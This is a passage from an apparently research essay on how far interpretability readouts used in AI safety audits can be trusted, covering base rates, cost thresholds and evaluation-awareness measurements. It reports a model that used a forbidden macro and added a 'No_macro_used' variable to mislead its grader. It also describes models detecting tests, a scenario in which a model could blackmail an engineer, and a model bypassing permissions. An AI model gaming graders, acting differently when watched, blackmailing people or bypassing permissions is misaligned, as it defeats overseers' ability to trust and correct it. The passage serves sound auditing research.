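where π is the share of right answers on the test and π′ is the share in the audit.

The auditor seldom knows π′, but can try several values. An answer with a score of 80% has about a 6% probability of being right if 1% of answers are right, and 60% if 20% are. If 5% of answers are right, an answer needs an original score of about 98% to have an 80% probability of being right. Agreement over twenty replies can't produce that score, since the nearest possible values are 95% and 100%.

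The same problem affects filters. If only 5% of the answers were right, the precision of Bauer and colleagues' eight-of-ten agreement filter would fall from 94.3% to about 50%.

These calculations assume that right answers get high scores equally often in both settings, and that the same is true of wrong answers. But an oracle reading a target with no secret might spread its replies over many guesses, which would make false alarms rarer than the formula predicts. It might also repeat one answer from its own training every time, which would make false alarms more common. As a first test, researchers could correct the benchmark's Platt-scaled scores for the lower accuracy on the ten test words and see how much of the remaining ECE disappears.

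### How the costs set the threshold

To act on a readout, an auditor needs a threshold as well as a probability. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss, and p the probability that the readout is right. Acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and ignoring it has an expected cost of pM. Acting is therefore better when

p > F / (F + M)

*MICE for CATs*, by Subramani and colleagues, uses the same rule. Its threshold of 0.9 for risky software commands corresponds to a false alarm being nine times as bad as a miss. If a false alarm is one ninth as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.1.

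The right threshold depends on the action, so one audit can need several. Suppose it takes a day to investigate a lead, and missing a real hidden objective would be as bad as losing 50 days. The threshold for investigating is then 1/51, or about 2%. If withdrawing a sound model would be as bad as leaving a compromised one in use, the threshold for withdrawing is 50%. The readout with a score of 80% and a true probability of 24% would justify investigating the model but not withdrawing it. An auditor who treated the score as the probability would withdraw the model.

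Subramani and colleagues measured the losses such overconfidence can cause. When a correct command gained 1 point and an incorrect one lost 9, Llama3.2-3B lost an average of 1.53 points per proposed command by acting on its raw answer probability. After a simple recalibration with labeled examples, the average was 0.00, the same as never acting. Recalibration prevented the losses, but the recalibrated probability still didn't identify enough correct commands to gain points.

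If the auditor can't estimate p, they can check the top-ranked readouts up to a fixed budget instead of using a threshold, but they won't know how likely the next readout on the list is to be right.

### What recent audits report

In published audits, Anthropic relies mostly on NLAs and other tools that don't attach a probability to each claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview in which the model was told to avoid macros in a piece of code. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The NLA's explanations described this as a way to mislead the grader, although the model had not stated that motive. The explanations fit the behavior well, but the description of the case doesn't include an estimate of how often the NLA would suggest such a motive where none existed.

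The same team's study of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 gives something closer to an error rate. Explanations mentioned a test in 4% of ordinary coding transcripts, which serves as an approximate noise floor. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own text.

That noise floor is uncertain because two flagged transcripts out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation with a rate of 6% is therefore not clearly above it. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of them. This agreement shows that the grader can detect whether an explanation mentions a test, but it doesn't show whether the explanation is true of the model.

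To check the explanations, the team tested whether the measured rate of evaluation awareness changed as expected under different conditions. The rate rose when they steered the model toward a representation of being tested and fell when they steered away from it. With more realistic prompts, it was equal or lower on all eleven evaluations they tried, though several of the differences were within the noise. These results are good evidence that the measure responds to evaluation awareness, but not that its percentages are calibrated. In one evaluation, where the model could blackmail an engineer, the measure flagged fewer transcripts than the model's written remarks did, because the team sampled only 50 tokens from a response of several thousand and often missed the relevant passage.

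*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the scoring method in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's report on the model's safety tests. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge then gives a score from 1 to 10 for a state such as evaluation awareness. A score of 2 to 5 means the evidence is weak or the state is unconnected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect the state to a particular choice. For evaluation awareness, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

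A score of 6 on this scale combines the strength of the evidence with the role the state plays, so it is not a 60% probability. How close the reported 43% is to the true share depends on how often the process makes mistakes. Suppose it flags 80% of the transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice. If it also flags 10% of the others, a reported 43% corresponds to a true share of about 47%. If it flags 30% of the others, the true share is 26%. The increase from 36% to 43% between models could also come from a change in the error rates. Testing the process on transcripts where researchers had deliberately created or removed the awareness would help to measure these error rates.

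cheema has a different complaint, that the system card gives little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness changes the model's behavior. No confidence in a readout could settle that. A readout can be right that a model represents a test and still leave open whether the model would have acted differently without it.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether activation readouts help a predictor judge if a prompt edit will change a model's behavior. They built an automated system that finds unexpected behavior in a model's responses, edits the prompt, and measures across 30 responses whether the behavior becomes more or less common. They then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8 in the main experiments, the original transcript and one proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behavior. Some versions of the predictor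 could also make five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder applied to the target model.

None of the tools improved the predictions overall. This held for two target models and three families of predictor, even after attempts to get the predictors to use the tools better. The tools did help in some cases, such as when a model wrote faulty code for generating random numbers and the NLA's description pointed to misleading parameter names as the cause. But other readouts offset these successes by missing the relevant information or misleading the predictor. The readouts usually mentioned both the behavior and the feature of the prompt in question, which the transcript already showed, but almost never stated that the feature caused the behavior.

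The behaviors in this test, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories, were simpler than those in most system cards. A more elaborate behavior, such as writing code to fool a grader, may be represented more clearly in the activations. Karvonen and colleagues still regard the result as discouraging, because a tool that doesn't help when the answer is easy to check may not help when it is hard to check.

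They also point out that claims about what a model believed often imply that the belief affected what it did. An audit might report that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it viewed doing so as forbidden. They recommend treating such conclusions as suggestive until an experiment on the prompt or the activations supports them. High confidence in the readout can't replace that experiment, because it applies only to what the model represented, not to what it would otherwise have done.

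Most case studies in system cards also lack a comparison with a reader who saw only the transcript, so it is usually unclear how much the tools added. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that future investigations separate what the transcript shows from what only the tools reveal.
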